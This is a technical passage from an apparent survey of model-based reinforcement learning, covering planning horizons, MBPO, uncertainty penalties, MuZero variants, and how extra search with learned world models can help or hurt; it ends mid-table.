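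The effect also appears with realistic amounts of data. Arumugam et al. repeated an experiment by Jiang et al., building models from 5, 10, 20 or 50 short random trajectories, with 1,000 datasets of each size. The true discount factor was 0.99, but an intermediate one gave the best policies. The best discount factor rose as the data increased. They got almost the same pattern by keeping the full horizon and making the planner assume that it would sometimes act at random. This suggests that the benefit comes from limiting how closely a plan can fit the model, and that a shorter horizon is only one way to do it.

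The best horizon can differ from state to state. *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes an agent that learns how much error builds up around each state and plans further ahead where the model is reliable. With this method, the block-pushing robot could use long rollouts while the pusher moves through empty space and short ones near a corner.

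### Why a planner still has to reach its target

Discounting is different from cutting a rollout short, so this advice doesn't contradict the evidence from MPC, where planners did much better when their rollouts were long enough to reach the target.

Suppose the only reward is 20 steps away. Lowering the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.9 shortens the effective horizon from 100 steps to 10, but the agent still heads for the reward, because it is worth 0.9²⁰ = 0.12 of its full size and nothing else earns anything. If a planner simulates only five steps, its rollouts contain no reward, so it needs a good value function to account for what lies beyond the last state. If it scores that state by its distance from the goal instead, the agent may move the wrong way.

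The amount of data also differs. Jiang and colleagues' advice applies when model error is the larger problem. In the MPC experiments of Alrasheed and colleagues, the learned model could still rank actions well over twenty steps, and a longer rollout helped even more when a simulator replaced the learned model. The bound predicts this, because a simulator makes no errors, so the term 2k²c disappears and the longest horizon is best.

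The planning horizon needs to be long enough to show whether a plan is making progress, but no longer than the model can predict reliably. Sometimes no horizon meets both conditions. More data, nearer subgoals or a good value function can then help.

### Short rollouts from real states

Model-based policy optimization (MBPO) limits how much the policy can exploit model errors by using short simulated rollouts. Each rollout starts from a state in a store of real transitions and lasts only one or a few steps. The policy and critic then train on a mixture of real and simulated transitions. Errors have few steps in which to build up, and the critic passes information about later rewards back to earlier states.

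Barkley and Fridovich-Keil (2024), in *Stealing That Free Lunch*, tested MBPO outside the tasks that made it popular. They compared it with soft actor-critic (SAC), the method MBPO uses to train its policy. On its own, SAC learns only from real transitions. They limited MBPO's rollouts to one step so that errors could not accumulate within a rollout, and 95% of each training batch was generated by the model.

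On six Gym tasks, MBPO learned faster than SAC and finished with higher scores. On 15 DeepMind Control tasks, it at best roughly matched SAC. In six of them, its policy never got better than a random one, though SAC learned all six. The two benchmarks use the same physics engine and include similar tasks. ALM, another method that trains on imagined data, failed on the same six tasks but learned well when the researchers removed the imagined data.

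Prediction error partly explained MBPO's failures. It settled below 25% on the Gym tasks and above 25% on the six tasks where MBPO failed, exceeding 100% on the two with a one-legged hopper. But Barkley and Fridovich-Keil tried larger networks, more training and other settings on two of the failed tasks, and these reduced the error without improving the policy. They then replaced the learned model with the simulator, which makes perfect predictions. This let MBPO learn where it had failed before, but on four of the six tasks they tested, it still didn't consistently learn faster than SAC.

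So training on imagined data can be worse than training without it, and even perfect imagined data may not help. One possible reason is that MBPO updates its networks twenty times for each real step, compared with once for SAC, and networks can lose the ability to learn after too many updates. Periodically resetting the policy and critic improved MBPO's performance on some tasks, but SAC with the same resets did better still.

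### What went wrong inside the model

Barkley and Fridovich-Keil had concluded that the gap was fundamental. Their follow-up, *A Forensic Analysis of Synthetic Data in RL* (2025), traces much of it to two details of how MBPO trains its model.

The model learns to predict the next state and the reward together. In the failed tasks, the numbers describing the state were on a different scale from the reward, which lies between 0 and 1, so errors in the predicted reward hardly affected the training loss. On a task where a humanoid has to stand up, the model predicted rewards near zero even for states that earned much more. Because the model generated most of the training data, the critic learned to predict low returns for every action.

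The model also predicted the change from one state to the next instead of the next state itself. This is common practice and works well when states change slowly, but on the humanoid task it made the predictions much more uncertain. Barkley and Fridovich-Keil put all the targets on the same scale and had the model predict the next state directly. Neither change was enough alone, but together they let MBPO outperform SAC on five of the seven tasks counted as failures in the follow-up, while keeping its good results on Gym.

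The two hopper tasks remained unsolved. Their observations include a contact sensor whose reading jumps when the foot touches the ground, and the model's smooth bell-shaped predictions can't represent a jump. Removing the sensor let the repaired MBPO match SAC on one of them.

These failures are nearly the opposite of model exploitation, in which a policy pursues rewards that exist only in the model. Here the policy learned to ignore real rewards. Short rollouts don't prevent this, because the error is present from the first step. The repair weakens the claim that imagined data is harmful in itself, though it doesn't explain why a perfect model did not consistently beat SAC.

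### Penalties for uncertainty

If an agent has only a fixed set of recordings, it can't check a promising plan in the real world. MOPO and MOReL, two methods from 2020, respond by making uncertain predictions less attractive. MOPO subtracts a penalty from each predicted reward:

r̃ = r̂ − βu,

where u is an estimate of the model's uncertainty and β sets how cautious to be. MOReL is stricter. As *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* describes it, any transition that is too uncertain leads to a state from which the agent can't leave.

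Suppose a familiar push has a predicted reward of 10 and an uncertainty of 1, and the corner tap has a predicted reward of 12 and an uncertainty of 4. With β = 1 the scores are 9 and 8, so the policy learns the push. With β = 0.5 they are 9.5 and 10, so it learns the tap. A very large β would keep the policy close to the behavior in the recordings, including its mistakes. The right β depends on how accurate the model is, which is unknown. Dreamer 4 directly penalizes the policy for departing from the human players' behavior. This has the same drawback, since it discourages good strategies that no player showed.

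Penalties also depend on uncertainty being high where the model is wrong. Agents often estimate it by training several networks and measuring how much their predictions vary. If all the networks share a flaw, they can agree on a wrong answer. Barkley and Fridovich-Keil tested two descendants of MBPO on the humanoid task. M2AC discards uncertain transitions and lowers the rewards of others, and MACURA rejects transitions whose uncertainty is above an adaptive threshold. Both did no better than a random policy until the researchers repaired the underlying model. (They tested agents that could collect new data, so the result doesn't show how MOPO or MOReL would do on fixed recordings.)

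### Fresh data

The most direct defence is to let the policy act and add the results to the training data. If the robot tries the corner tap and the block spins away, the next version of the model can learn from it. DayDreamer does this on physical robots, updating its world model and its policy while the latest policy gathers new experience. World-VLA-Loop likewise feeds the updated policy's attempts back into its video model. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* explains that a simulator that never changes fails most often in the states that a changed policy visits.

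Collecting new data takes time, and on a robot it may not be safe. Hafner and colleagues chose to train Dreamer 4 entirely from recordings because running a half-trained policy is often impractical on real machines. They list adding small amounts of corrective real experience as future work.

Fresh data also corrects a model much better when it overvalues an action than when it undervalues one. The policy tries overvalued actions and records their actual results, but it avoids undervalued actions, so the recordings never include the evidence that would correct the model. This happened on the humanoid task, where the model predicted rewards near zero, which left the policy no better than random. A random policy seldom gets a humanoid to its feet. To correct such errors, an agent has to try actions that its own model rates as poor.

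## Tree search inside a learned model

Tree search runs a model at the moment of acting, as MPC does. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) presented MuZero as a successor to AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that plays Go, chess and shogi at a superhuman level and searches with the true rules of each game. MuZero uses its search both to choose actions and to train its policy, so the same search serves as decision-time and background planning. It gets a list of legal moves for the current position only. Deeper in the tree, it relies entirely on its learned model, so its search can include illegal moves or continue after the game has ended.

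### Three networks

MuZero's model has three parts:

- The representation network turns recent observations, such as the last eight Go positions or the last 32 Atari frames, into a latent state.
- The dynamics network takes a latent state and an action, and outputs a reward and the next latent state.
- The prediction network takes a latent state and outputs a value and a policy, which gives a probability for each action.

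MuZero's training never compares a latent state with an observation, so the model has the freedom that value equivalence allows. *Cost-Driven Representation Learning for Linear Quadratic Gaussian Control* (2026) mathematically analyzes this way of learning a latent state in the much simpler setting of linear systems with Gaussian noise.

### A search with five simulations

A search consists of many simulations, each of which adds one state to the tree. A simulation has three stages:

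1. **Selection.** Starting from the current state, the search repeatedly takes the action with the highest score, until it reaches an action it hasn't tried.
2. **Expansion.** The dynamics network computes the reward and latent state that follow from the new action. The prediction network gives that state a value and a policy.
3. **Backup.** The search adds the discounted rewards along the path to the new state's value, and uses the total to update the average for every action on the path.

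The score of action a is

Q(a) + c · P(a) · √N / (1 + N(a)),

where Q(a) is the action's average value so far, P(a) is its probability under the learned policy (the policy prior), N(a) is the number of times the search has taken it from that state, and N is the total for all actions there. The number c starts at 1.25 and grows very slowly. An untried action has a Q of zero.

Suppose the robot can push the block directly or go around it first, and the policy prior gives these actions probabilities of 60% and 40%. For simplicity, assume no discounting and no rewards within the search. The first simulation starts with a tie, which we break in favour of the higher prior.

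| Simulation | Score, push directly | Score, go around | Action taken | Value of new state | New average for that action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | Push | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 0.68 | 0.50 | Push | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0.55 | 0.71 | Go around | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 0.63 | 1.03 | Go around | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| 5 | 0.70 | 1.03 | Go around | 0.7 | 0.7 |

The second simulation looks one step beyond the direct push and finds a worse state, perhaps because the block has turned. That lowers the average enough for the search to try the other action. By the end, the direct push has two visits and going around has three, so the search has changed the policy from 60/40 to 40/60. Its estimate for the current state is the average of the five values, 0.5. (The real program also rescales the averages to lie between 0 and 1, using the highest and lowest values in the tree.)

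### From search results to training targets

MuZero plays by choosing actions in proportion to their visits, and stores the visit shares along with what happened. To train, it takes a recorded position, encodes it and runs the dynamics network for K = 5 steps along the actions it actually took. The loss for a position at time t is

Σ [ℓʳ(uₜ₊ₖ, rₖ) + ℓᵛ(zₜ₊ₖ, vₖ) + ℓᵖ(πₜ₊ₖ, pₖ)], with k running from 0 to K,

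plus a small penalty on large network weights. Each ℓ measures the gap between a target and a prediction:

- The predicted reward r should match the observed reward u.
- The predicted value v should match z. In board games, z is the final result. In Atari, it is the sum of the next ten discounted rewards plus the search's value estimate for the state after them.
- The predicted policy p should match the visit shares π from the search at that later position.

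In the example, training would move the prior towards 40/60, and the next search from a similar state would start with a better guess. A model error that distorts the search also distorts the policy's training. Model errors affect the value targets less, because these targets come at least partly from real results.

MuZero Reanalyze, a variant of MuZero, repeats the search on old recordings with the newest networks to get better training targets from the same data. In 2019, with 200 million frames of experience per Atari game, its median score was 731% of a human player's. The best earlier method in that comparison scored 431%.

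### More simulations in Go and Atari

In the 2019 tests, MuZero was slightly stronger than AlphaZero at Go with 800 simulations per move. Schrittwieser and colleagues then gave both programs more time, and MuZero still played about as well as AlphaZero at up to 10 seconds per move. The 800-simulation searches used in training took about 0.1 seconds, so the learned model remained useful in searches about a hundred times as long.

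AlphaZero and MuZero were equally strong, so replacing the rules with a learned model did not visibly weaken the program as a whole. This doesn't prove that the learned model was as accurate as the rules, because both programs also have separately trained policy and value networks.

Search helped much less on the 57 Atari games. MuZero had trained with 50 simulations per search. Its average score rose slightly as the number of simulations increased to about 100, then levelled off and fell a little. It played well even with one simulation, which amounts to following the policy prior. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest that the model was less accurate in Atari, and that by the end of training the policy had already learned most of what search could add.

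Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024), in *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, examined the model's accuracy directly by training smaller versions of MuZero with a decoder that turned latent states back into images. The decoder changed the training but had no consistent effect on playing strength. In 9×9 Go and Gomoku (five in a row), the decoded boards stayed close to the real ones for many steps. In three Atari games, the decoded images were good for about five steps, the length of the training rollouts, and small moving objects such as the ball in Breakout often disappeared.

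Similarly, more simulations kept improving play in both board games, but thousands of simulations made play worse in Breakout and Ms. Pacman. The number of simulations made no difference in Pong, where the agent already had the best possible score.

In 9×9 Go, a search with 400 simulations reached an average depth of about 15 steps, three times the length of the training rollouts. Individual value predictions became less accurate with depth, but the search averages them. Guei and colleagues found that averaging greatly reduced the error in Go but made little difference in Pong, where the errors were systematic.

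### Which tasks gain from search

A strong result with many simulations doesn't show whether search mattered during training or only during play. In *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*, Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020) separated these effects by training versions of MuZero that used search for some purposes and not others. They tested eight tasks, including Acrobot, a double pendulum the agent must swing upright; Minipacman, a simplified Ms. Pacman with changing mazes; and Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes.

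In the table, a score of 100 matches the full program and 0 matches an untrained one. All the versions shown acted without search when tested. One used deep search only to compute training targets, another only to choose actions while gathering data, and a third for both.

| Task | Search for targets | Search for gathering data | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | 0 | 28 | 33 |
| Cheetah | 89 | 76 | 95 |
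| Humanoid | 77 | 86 | 88 |
| Hero (Atari) | 92 | 109 | 100 |
| Ms. Pacman (Atari) | 46 | 58 | 93 |
| Minipacman | 68 | 105 | 97 |
| Sokoban | 69 | 0 | 88 |
| 9×9 Go | 49 | 35 | 56 |

A version that looked only one step ahead in training had a median score of 47. Using search for both purposes in training raised the median to 90, which was most of the benefit. Search at test time added the rest. It helped greatly in two tasks, raising the win rate in Go against Pachi, a strong amateur-level program, from 40% to 72% and tripling the score in Acrobot. In Sokoban, it raised the share of puzzles solved from 85% to 97%.

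Deep search was often unnecessary. When Hamrick and colleagues limited the tree to two steps during training, the policy performed reasonably well even in Go and Sokoban. Deeper trees improved results in Go, Sokoban, Acrobot and Ms. Pacman but worsened them in Minipacman. In another test, the search used the scoring rule only for its first action and then sampled actions from the policy prior. This made a detectable difference only in Go.

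Better prediction at test time also had a small effect. Hamrick and colleagues replaced the learned model with the real simulator in seven of the tasks, leaving out Go, and the median score rose by only about 2 percentage points. The exception was Ms. Pacman, where the simulator more than doubled the score at 625 simulations. But the simulator contains information that isn't on the screen, such as when the ghosts will stop being edible, so no learned model could have produced all of that gain.

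They also trained some agents to reconstruct observations from the latent state. These agents usually started improving sooner, and their models became somewhat more accurate, but their final scores barely changed. The exception was Acrobot with search used only for targets, where agents had previously earned no reward and now earned some. After long training on one task, a model built to predict rewards, values and policies therefore seems to lose little by not reconstructing observations as well.

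### Search in unfamiliar mazes

Planning with a learned model can help less in new situations than people often expect. Hamrick and colleagues trained Minipacman agents on 5, 10 or 100 mazes and tested them on others, including mazes of a different design. Searching with the learned model improved scores very slightly up to 125 simulations, but scores dropped sharply beyond that.

The simulator gave larger gains, especially to agents trained on few mazes. Scores still levelled off far below those of agents trained on the test mazes, and began to fall at 3,125 simulations. The simulator makes no prediction errors, so the remaining errors must have come from the policy and value networks, which had not been trained on such mazes.

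The same weakness appeared in a simpler test with breadth-first search, which tries every action at one depth before going deeper and ignores the policy prior. Performance collapsed even in the simulator, because the value network was unreliable in states that the policy would rarely reach. Chang and colleagues later found a similar problem when they added MPC to MR.Q.

### What MuZero's model learns

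The dynamics network trains only on actions that MuZero took, so it may be wrong about the others. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) tested this on CartPole, Breakout and a version of LunarLander without randomness, using 20 or 30 trained agents per task. It compared the total reward the model predicted for a sequence of actions with the real total.

For the agent's own behaviour, the model predicted one or two steps ahead very accurately, but its error grew steadily as predictions extended to five or ten steps, the length of the training rollouts. The model was therefore not fully value equivalent even for the policy that had gathered its data. He et al. also tested every possible sequence of eight actions in CartPole and of four actions in the other tasks. The error tended to be larger for sequences the agent was less likely to choose.

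They also used models from one stage of training to evaluate the same agent's policy from another. Each model was most accurate for the policy from its own stage. In CartPole and LunarLander, early models gave very inaccurate estimates of how well the better, later policies would perform. A search can't reliably find a good strategy if its model underestimates that strategy's value.

To see how far this limits planning, He and colleagues removed the value network from the search and estimated each new state's value with random rollouts in the model. They ran this search with the policy prior and with equal probabilities for all actions:

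| Task | Equal probabilities | With the policy prior |
|---|---|---|
| CartPole | Worked partly, far below search with the true model | Better than the prior alone |
| LunarLander | Failed completely | Better than the prior alone |
| Breakout | Failed completely | No better than the prior alone |

Even with the prior, the gains in CartPole and LunarLander were much smaller than with the true model. The prior helps because it directs the search to actions like those in the training data, where the model is more accurate. In CartPole, trajectories had smaller value errors when the prior guided the search.

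This protection can also make the search miss good moves. Suppose there are two moves, with priors of 99% and 1%, and the favoured one keeps an average value of 0.5. Under the scoring rule, the search doesn't try the other move until about 1,600 simulations have passed, twice the number MuZero uses in Go, so it would miss that move even if it were the best one. During training, MuZero adds random noise to the prior at the root so that it occasionally explores moves with low priors.

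He and colleagues speculate that the model's main contribution is a better representation of values and policies, which would support the view that learning to predict helps more than planning. Their own results cast some doubt on this. The complete MuZero, with its value network, did substantially better than its policy prior throughout training in all three tasks, including Breakout. The value network can only evaluate an imagined move through the latent state that the dynamics network produces, so the model still helped the search.

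### When there are too many actions

MuZero gives every action its own branch. That is feasible with 18 joystick actions or 362 Go moves, but not for a robot with many joints. If each of 21 joints could take just five settings, there would be about 480 trillion combinations.

*Learning and Planning in Complex Action Spaces* (Hubert, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2021) introduced Sampled MuZero, which draws a few actions from the policy at each state and searches only among those. The search has to correct for the sampling, because an action that is drawn often already has more weight, and multiplying by its probability under the policy would count the policy's preference twice. If 7 of 10 samples are the same push, the search uses the sample shares as its prior, 70% for that push and 30% for the rest.

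In Go, Sampled MuZero played nearly as well with 50 sampled moves per state as with all 362, though each setting had only one training run. It also learned to control a simulated humanoid with 56 action variables, using less than a tenth of the experience earlier methods needed.

Tree search is also hard to spread across processors, because each simulation depends on the results of earlier ones. *TransZero* (2025) uses a transformer to expand parts of MuZero's tree in parallel. *OptionZero* (2025) adds learned options, which are sequences of actions that the search can treat as a single move.

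### Chance and hidden information

The original dynamics network predicts one next state for each action. In backgammon, the best reply depends on the dice, and one predicted state can't represent every roll.

*Planning in Stochastic Environments with a Learned Model* (Antonoglou et al., 2022) describes Stochastic MuZero, which splits each step in two. The model first predicts an afterstate, the situation after the action but before any chance event. It then predicts probabilities for a set of learned codes representing possible outcomes, and the search samples one each time it reaches an afterstate. The program matched or exceeded the best results in backgammon and the number puzzle 2048, and was as strong as MuZero in Go. Hecate He (2022) reports in Synced that it also did at least as well as earlier methods that used a perfect simulator of the chance events.

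Hidden information is harder to handle because the agent doesn't know which state it is in. Schrittwieser and colleagues say that MuZero doesn't directly address games such as poker. *Vector Quantized Models for Planning* (2021) uses discrete codes for both partially observed and random environments. It treats a chess opponent as part of the environment and searches over the agent's moves and codes for the opponent's replies. In that setting, it clearly outperformed a version of MuZero trained on recorded games.

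Hubert and colleagues gave Sampled MuZero a recurrent memory and tested it on robot tasks with delays, noise and missing observations. It scored 289 on the easy version of the humanoid task and 109 on the medium version, far above the other methods with reported scores. On the hard version it scored 1.2, no better than those methods.

### Learning from little data

MuZero needs a great deal of experience when its only training signals are rewards, values and policies. EfficientZero, a 2021 successor, adds a loss that pulls each predicted latent state towards the encoding of the real next observation, so the model must predict more than value equivalence requires. *EfficientZero V2* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) keeps this loss and extends the method to continuous actions.

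They compared agents on 26 Atari games after about two hours of play, where 1 is the human score:

| Agent | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| MuZero | 0.56 | 0.23 |
| DreamerV3 | 1.12 | 0.49 |
| EfficientZero | 1.95 | 1.09 |
| EfficientZero V2 | 2.43 | 1.29 |

The increase in scores from MuZero to EfficientZero fits the idea that predicting more of the next state helps most when data are scarce. But EfficientZero also computes its value targets differently, so the scores don't isolate the effect of better prediction.

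EfficientZero V2 samples some candidate actions from its policy and others from a flatter version of the policy, so that unlikely actions are sampled more often. It then picks the candidate with the highest estimated value. On 20 DeepMind Control tasks with state variables as input, it averaged 723 points out of 1,000, close to TD-MPC2's 741, but predicted only 32 latent states per decision, compared with 9,216 for TD-MPC2. With camera images as input, it averaged 726, compared with 499 for DreamerV3.

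The search also supplies value targets. For old recordings, Wang and colleagues average the value estimates from a new search, because the recorded rewards came from an outdated policy. Early in training and for the newest data, errors in the model could make the search's estimates worse than the recorded rewards, so they instead use the recorded rewards for the next few steps and add the value network's estimate for what follows.

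## Whether more search gives better plans

A planner can try more action sequences, run more rounds of search or spend more computation on each prediction. With a perfect model and a perfect goal cost, trying more sequences can only improve the best plan. With a learned model, each extra sequence is also another chance for an error to make a poor plan look good. Thousands of simulations improved MuZero's play in Go but worsened it in Breakout. More search can also worsen the plans of planners that sample action sequences, such as the cross-entropy method (CEM), and of planners that follow gradients.

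### The optimizer's curse

Suppose the block-pushing robot compares plans that would all leave the block 5 cm from its outline. The model's error in predicting that distance is random, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1 cm. The predictions are right on average, but the planner picks the plan with the lowest predicted distance. When plans are nearly tied, it therefore picks the one with the most favorable error, an effect called the optimizer's curse.

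| Candidates | Expected error in the chosen plan's favour | Predicted distance | Real distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 cm | 3.46 cm | 5 cm |
| 100 | 2.51 cm | 2.49 cm | 5 cm |
| 1,000 | 3.24 cm | 1.76 cm | 5 cm |

The expected errors are the average maximums of 10, 100 and 1,000 draws from a standard normal distribution. With L candidates and errors of size σ, the maximum grows like σ√(2 log L) when L is large. Going from 100 candidates to 1,000 makes the chosen plan look 0.7 cm better without changing the actual result on the table.

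Candidates usually differ in real quality too. Let τ be the standard deviation of their true costs, and let m be the expected maximum from the table. If costs and errors are independent and normally distributed, the chosen plan looks better than the average candidate by m√(τ² + σ²), but it really is better by only

mτ² / √(τ² + σ²).

With τ and σ both 1 cm, the best-looking of 100 plans appears 3.5 cm better than average but is actually 1.8 cm better. With 1,000 plans, the apparent gain is 4.6 cm and the true gain is 2.3 cm. Half of the apparent gain is false in both cases, but searching the larger set still improves the chosen plan by 0.5 cm.

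More search makes plans worse only if the model's largest errors lie where the search is heading. This is a form of model exploitation. The method in *Latent Energy Action Planning with World Models* (2026) guards against it by also checking a decoded version of the predicted final state and moving the finished plan back within the permitted range of actions.

### Choosing from more candidates

To isolate how the number of candidates affects the planner's choice, Lu and colleagues reused the frozen candidates from their study of prediction error and varied how many the planner could choose from. Its choices kept improving with more candidates when it used real outcomes, but levelled off when it used predicted outcomes with the same goal cost.

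The calculation above is more optimistic than this result, because it implies that a planner using predictions always gets a fixed share of the gain it would get by choosing on real outcomes (71% when τ and σ are equal). Lu and colleagues suggest that the last candidates in a search are nearly tied, so adding more of them mostly gives the planner more prediction errors to choose from.

To remedy this, they score each candidate with three models trained from different random seeds. They put each model's costs on a common scale by subtracting the mean over the candidates and dividing by the standard deviation. A candidate's score is the average of its three scaled costs plus their standard deviation, which penalises disagreement between the models.

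Suppose the three models give plan A scaled costs of −2.0, −0.4 and −0.3, and plan B costs of −1.2, −1.1 and −1.3. A planner using only the first model would choose A. The average costs are −0.9 for A and −1.2 for B, so a planner using the averages would choose B. Adding the disagreement penalty widens B's lead, with costs of −0.1 for A and −1.1 for B. If the models' errors were independent, averaging the three models would divide the error by √3, but it would not remove errors that all three share.

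On PushT with LeWorldModel, a consensus of three models reached 92.0% success over 250 test scenes. A single model reached 89.6% with the usual 300 samples per round and 89.3% with 900, which takes the same computation as the consensus. Tripling the search therefore did not improve success, while the consensus scored 2.7 percentage points higher than the single model with 900 samples, with an interval from 0.1 to 5.3.

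Gains elsewhere were small. Across nine preregistered comparisons, consensus raised success by an average of 0.5 points and beat a single model in six. This is probably because the three models shared too many of their errors. Lu and colleagues estimated that only 20% of the decision-relevant error on PushT was independent between models, and about 10% in TwoRoom and Wall. Combining models from different training recipes increased the independent share and led to better choices in all six pairings of model and task, though no single improvement could be clearly distinguished from noise.

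### Finding a good plan and recognising it

More search can also help a lot, as extra rollouts did in World-in-World. Zhang and Li compared a search of 320 action sequences with one of 9,000, the usual budget for these planners, in *Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?* (2026). They used DINO-WM and JEPA-WM, a similar model with the same frozen image encoder. The planner made one plan per episode and carried it out without new observations. Zhang and Li then ran every candidate from the last round of the search to see which would have worked.

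These are JEPA-WM's success rates over 144 episodes per row. In PointMaze, the agent pushes a ball through a U-shaped maze.

| Task | Sequences tried | Executed plan | At least one final candidate | Top-scored final candidate | Random final candidate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PushT | 320 | 12.5% | 26.4% | 18.1% | 1.8% |
| PushT | 9,000 | 67.4% | 68.8% | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| Wall | 320 | 27.1% | 36.1% | 29.9% | 3.9% |
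| Wall | 9,000 | 73.6% | 84.0% | 74.3% | 71.7% |
| PointMaze | 320 | 61.8% | 90.3% | 56.2% | 34.0% |
| PointMaze | 9,000 | 77.1% | 91.7% | 75.7% | 76.9% |

On PushT and Wall, the small search seldom found a working plan, and the large search found one much more often. On PointMaze, even the small search usually found a working plan, but the goal cost often ranked a failing one above it. After the large search, the top-scored candidate did about as well as a random one. Thirty rounds of selection had apparently removed most of the differences between candidates that the goal cost could detect, which fits Lu and colleagues' finding about choices within the last round.

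Extra computation is sometimes better used for replanning than for one large search. On PointMaze, replanning with 1,920 sequences in total succeeded 89.6% of the time, well above the rate for the single plan chosen from 9,000. On PushT, however, with the total number of sequences held equal, a single plan succeeded in 70 of 144 episodes, while replanning at every step succeeded in 52.

CEM uses the model's ranking in every round, so an early ranking error also affects which sequences it samples next. Cai, Stolzenburg and Obst (2026), in *World-Model Gradient Refinement in CEM*, measured this effect on two simulated robots, Walker and Cheetah. In the first of four rounds, they replaced the 32 sequences the model ranked highest with the 32 that actually did best. The model did all later ranking as usual. The final plan's real cost fell in all 12 combinations of task and training seed. A planner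 couldn't do this in practice, because it would have to execute every candidate first.

### The same number of better candidates

The kind of plans a search tries can matter as much as their number. DINO-WM takes actions in groups of five. Its standard planner draws all five independently, so their effects tend to cancel. If each draw has a standard deviation of 1, the average of the five has a standard deviation of 1/√5, or 0.45. In the recorded PushT data, where neighbouring actions are similar, the average has a standard deviation of 0.89. Most of the plans the planner samples are therefore jittery movements that barely push the block.

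Yin, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Planner in Latent World Model Evaluation*, changed the search to draw one action per block and repeat it five times. They kept the model, the goal cost and the number of sequences the same. Across three models and three tasks, failures fell from 135 to 61 in 1,188 episodes. At least 55% of the original failures were therefore avoidable without a better model, or at least 38% after allowing for chance.

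On Wall, the new search removed 11 of DINO-WM's 13 failures. Switching to the predictor of a newer model, DDP-WM, while keeping the old search removed two of the 13. A researcher comparing the two models with the standard planner could easily have attributed failures of the search to the predictor.

Repeated actions don't suit every planner. Yin and colleagues also tried them with a search method that executes a single sampled plan instead of an average of the best ones. It did better on Wall and PointMaze but worse on PushT, where 35% of the five-step movements in its plans were outside the range of the training data, compared with 0.7% under CEM. Averaging many good plans may prevent extreme actions in CEM.

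### Following the gradient

CEM only tries sequences and compares their scores. Because the model is a neural network, a planner can also calculate how the goal cost would change if each action changed slightly. Gradient-based planning uses this to improve one plan step by step:

a ← a − η∇C(a),

where a is the action sequence, C is its predicted goal cost, ∇C is the gradient and η sets the size of the step. If a push of length x has a cost of (x − 10)², the gradient at x = 4 is −12. With η = 0.1, the planner lengthens the push to 5.2, then to 6.16, and gradually approaches 10. Each step takes one rollout and a backward pass through it, while a round of CEM takes hundreds of rollouts.

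In *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning*, Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues (2025) found that gradient-based planning exploits DINO-WM's errors much more than CEM does. On 50 PointMaze trajectories, gradient steps kept lowering the predicted cost while the cost of the real outcome stayed high, whereas with CEM both costs fell together.

They suggest two reasons. Gradient steps may lead to action sequences unlike the training data, where predictions are worse. The predicted cost may also vary unevenly with the actions, with many false dips where the planner gets stuck, because ordinary training does nothing to make it smooth.

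If unfamiliar actions are the main problem, training the model on the planner's own plans should improve it. Agrawal and colleagues generated plans with the gradient planner, ran them in the simulator and trained the model on the outcomes. The new data included the actual outcomes of plans that the model had predicted would turn out better.

They also tried adversarial training, which needs no simulator. It slightly changes a recorded action and latent state in the way that most increases the prediction error, then trains the model to still predict the recorded outcome. This should make predictions less sensitive to tiny changes in the actions.

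| Task | Gradient planning, original model | After training on the planner's own plans | After adversarial training | CEM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PushT | 76% | 76% | 92% | 92% |
| Wall | 80% | 80% | 96% | 82% |
| PointMaze | 68% | 88% | 98% | 92% |
| Reacher | 42% | not tested | 76% | 66% |

Training on the planner's own plans helped only on PointMaze, and it didn't narrow the gap between predicted and real cost. Adversarial training smoothed the cost, narrowed the gap and helped on all four tasks, so the roughness of the cost seems to have been the larger problem. Gradient planning then matched or beat CEM on them in about a tenth of the time. *Parallel Stochastic Gradient-Based Planning for World Models* (2026) improves the gradient planner without changing how the model is trained.

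Gradients can also refine the best candidates inside CEM. Cai and colleagues compared this refinement with using the same amount of computation for more samples, in 52 trained TD-MPC2 models. For the ten models where the predicted improvement from refinement was large, it raised the return by an average of 68 points on a scale of about 1,000, compared with 0.2 for the other 42. The largest gains came on humanoid and dog robots, which have many joints and so are hard to search by sampling. However, the predicted improvement failed a test of ranking 24 new models by their real gains. Refinement also took longer for the same amount of computation. On six models, a typical decision took 41 milliseconds with refinement and 8 without.

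### More effort at one decision

Planners with different budgets soon reach different states, which makes it hard to tell what extra planning did at any one decision. Chen (2026), in *When More Planning Hurts Learned Planners for World Models*, avoided this by varying the budget at a single decision. The planner was a small network that uses gradients from LeWorldModel to revise a plan on PushT. Chen tested it in 16 contexts, pairing each of eight scenes with each of two related predictors. In each context, Chen replayed the same ten commands, then allowed 4, 8 or 12 updates at the next decision and 8 at every later one.

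The robot succeeded in 9 contexts with 4 updates, 8 contexts with 8 updates, and 7 contexts with 12 updates. No context that failed with fewer updates succeeded with more.

Both losses came from the same scene, and in both the robot failed even though the plan had a lower predicted cost. With the released predictor, the plan had a predicted cost of 19.7 after 4 updates, and the robot succeeded. After 8 or 12 updates, the predicted cost fell to 10.3 and the robot failed. With the other predictor, the predicted cost fell from 21.7 to 7.5 at 12 updates, and the robot also failed.

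The optimizer's curse would produce this pattern, but the experiment is weak evidence for it. The two predictors are related and the change occurred in only one scene, so the results amount to about one independent case. If extra updates were as likely to help as to hurt, a single changed scene would get worse half the time. Chen also notes that a misleading latent distance or a later decision could have caused the failures.

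### Learning how to search

Sommer and Schilling's learned planner, RP1, uses a trained network to choose each step, whereas gradient descent always steps in the direction of the gradient. At each refinement, RP1 rolls out the current plan and scores the predicted final state with a learned value function. The network takes the plan, the score and the score's gradient, and outputs a change to the whole plan.

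RP1 uses 9 rollouts per decision, compared with 9,000 for CEM. These are the success rates with LeWorldModel, using whichever goal cost worked better for CEM on each test:

| Test | CEM, 9,000 rollouts | RP1, 9 rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| TwoRoom, goal 25 steps away | 100.0% | 100.0% |
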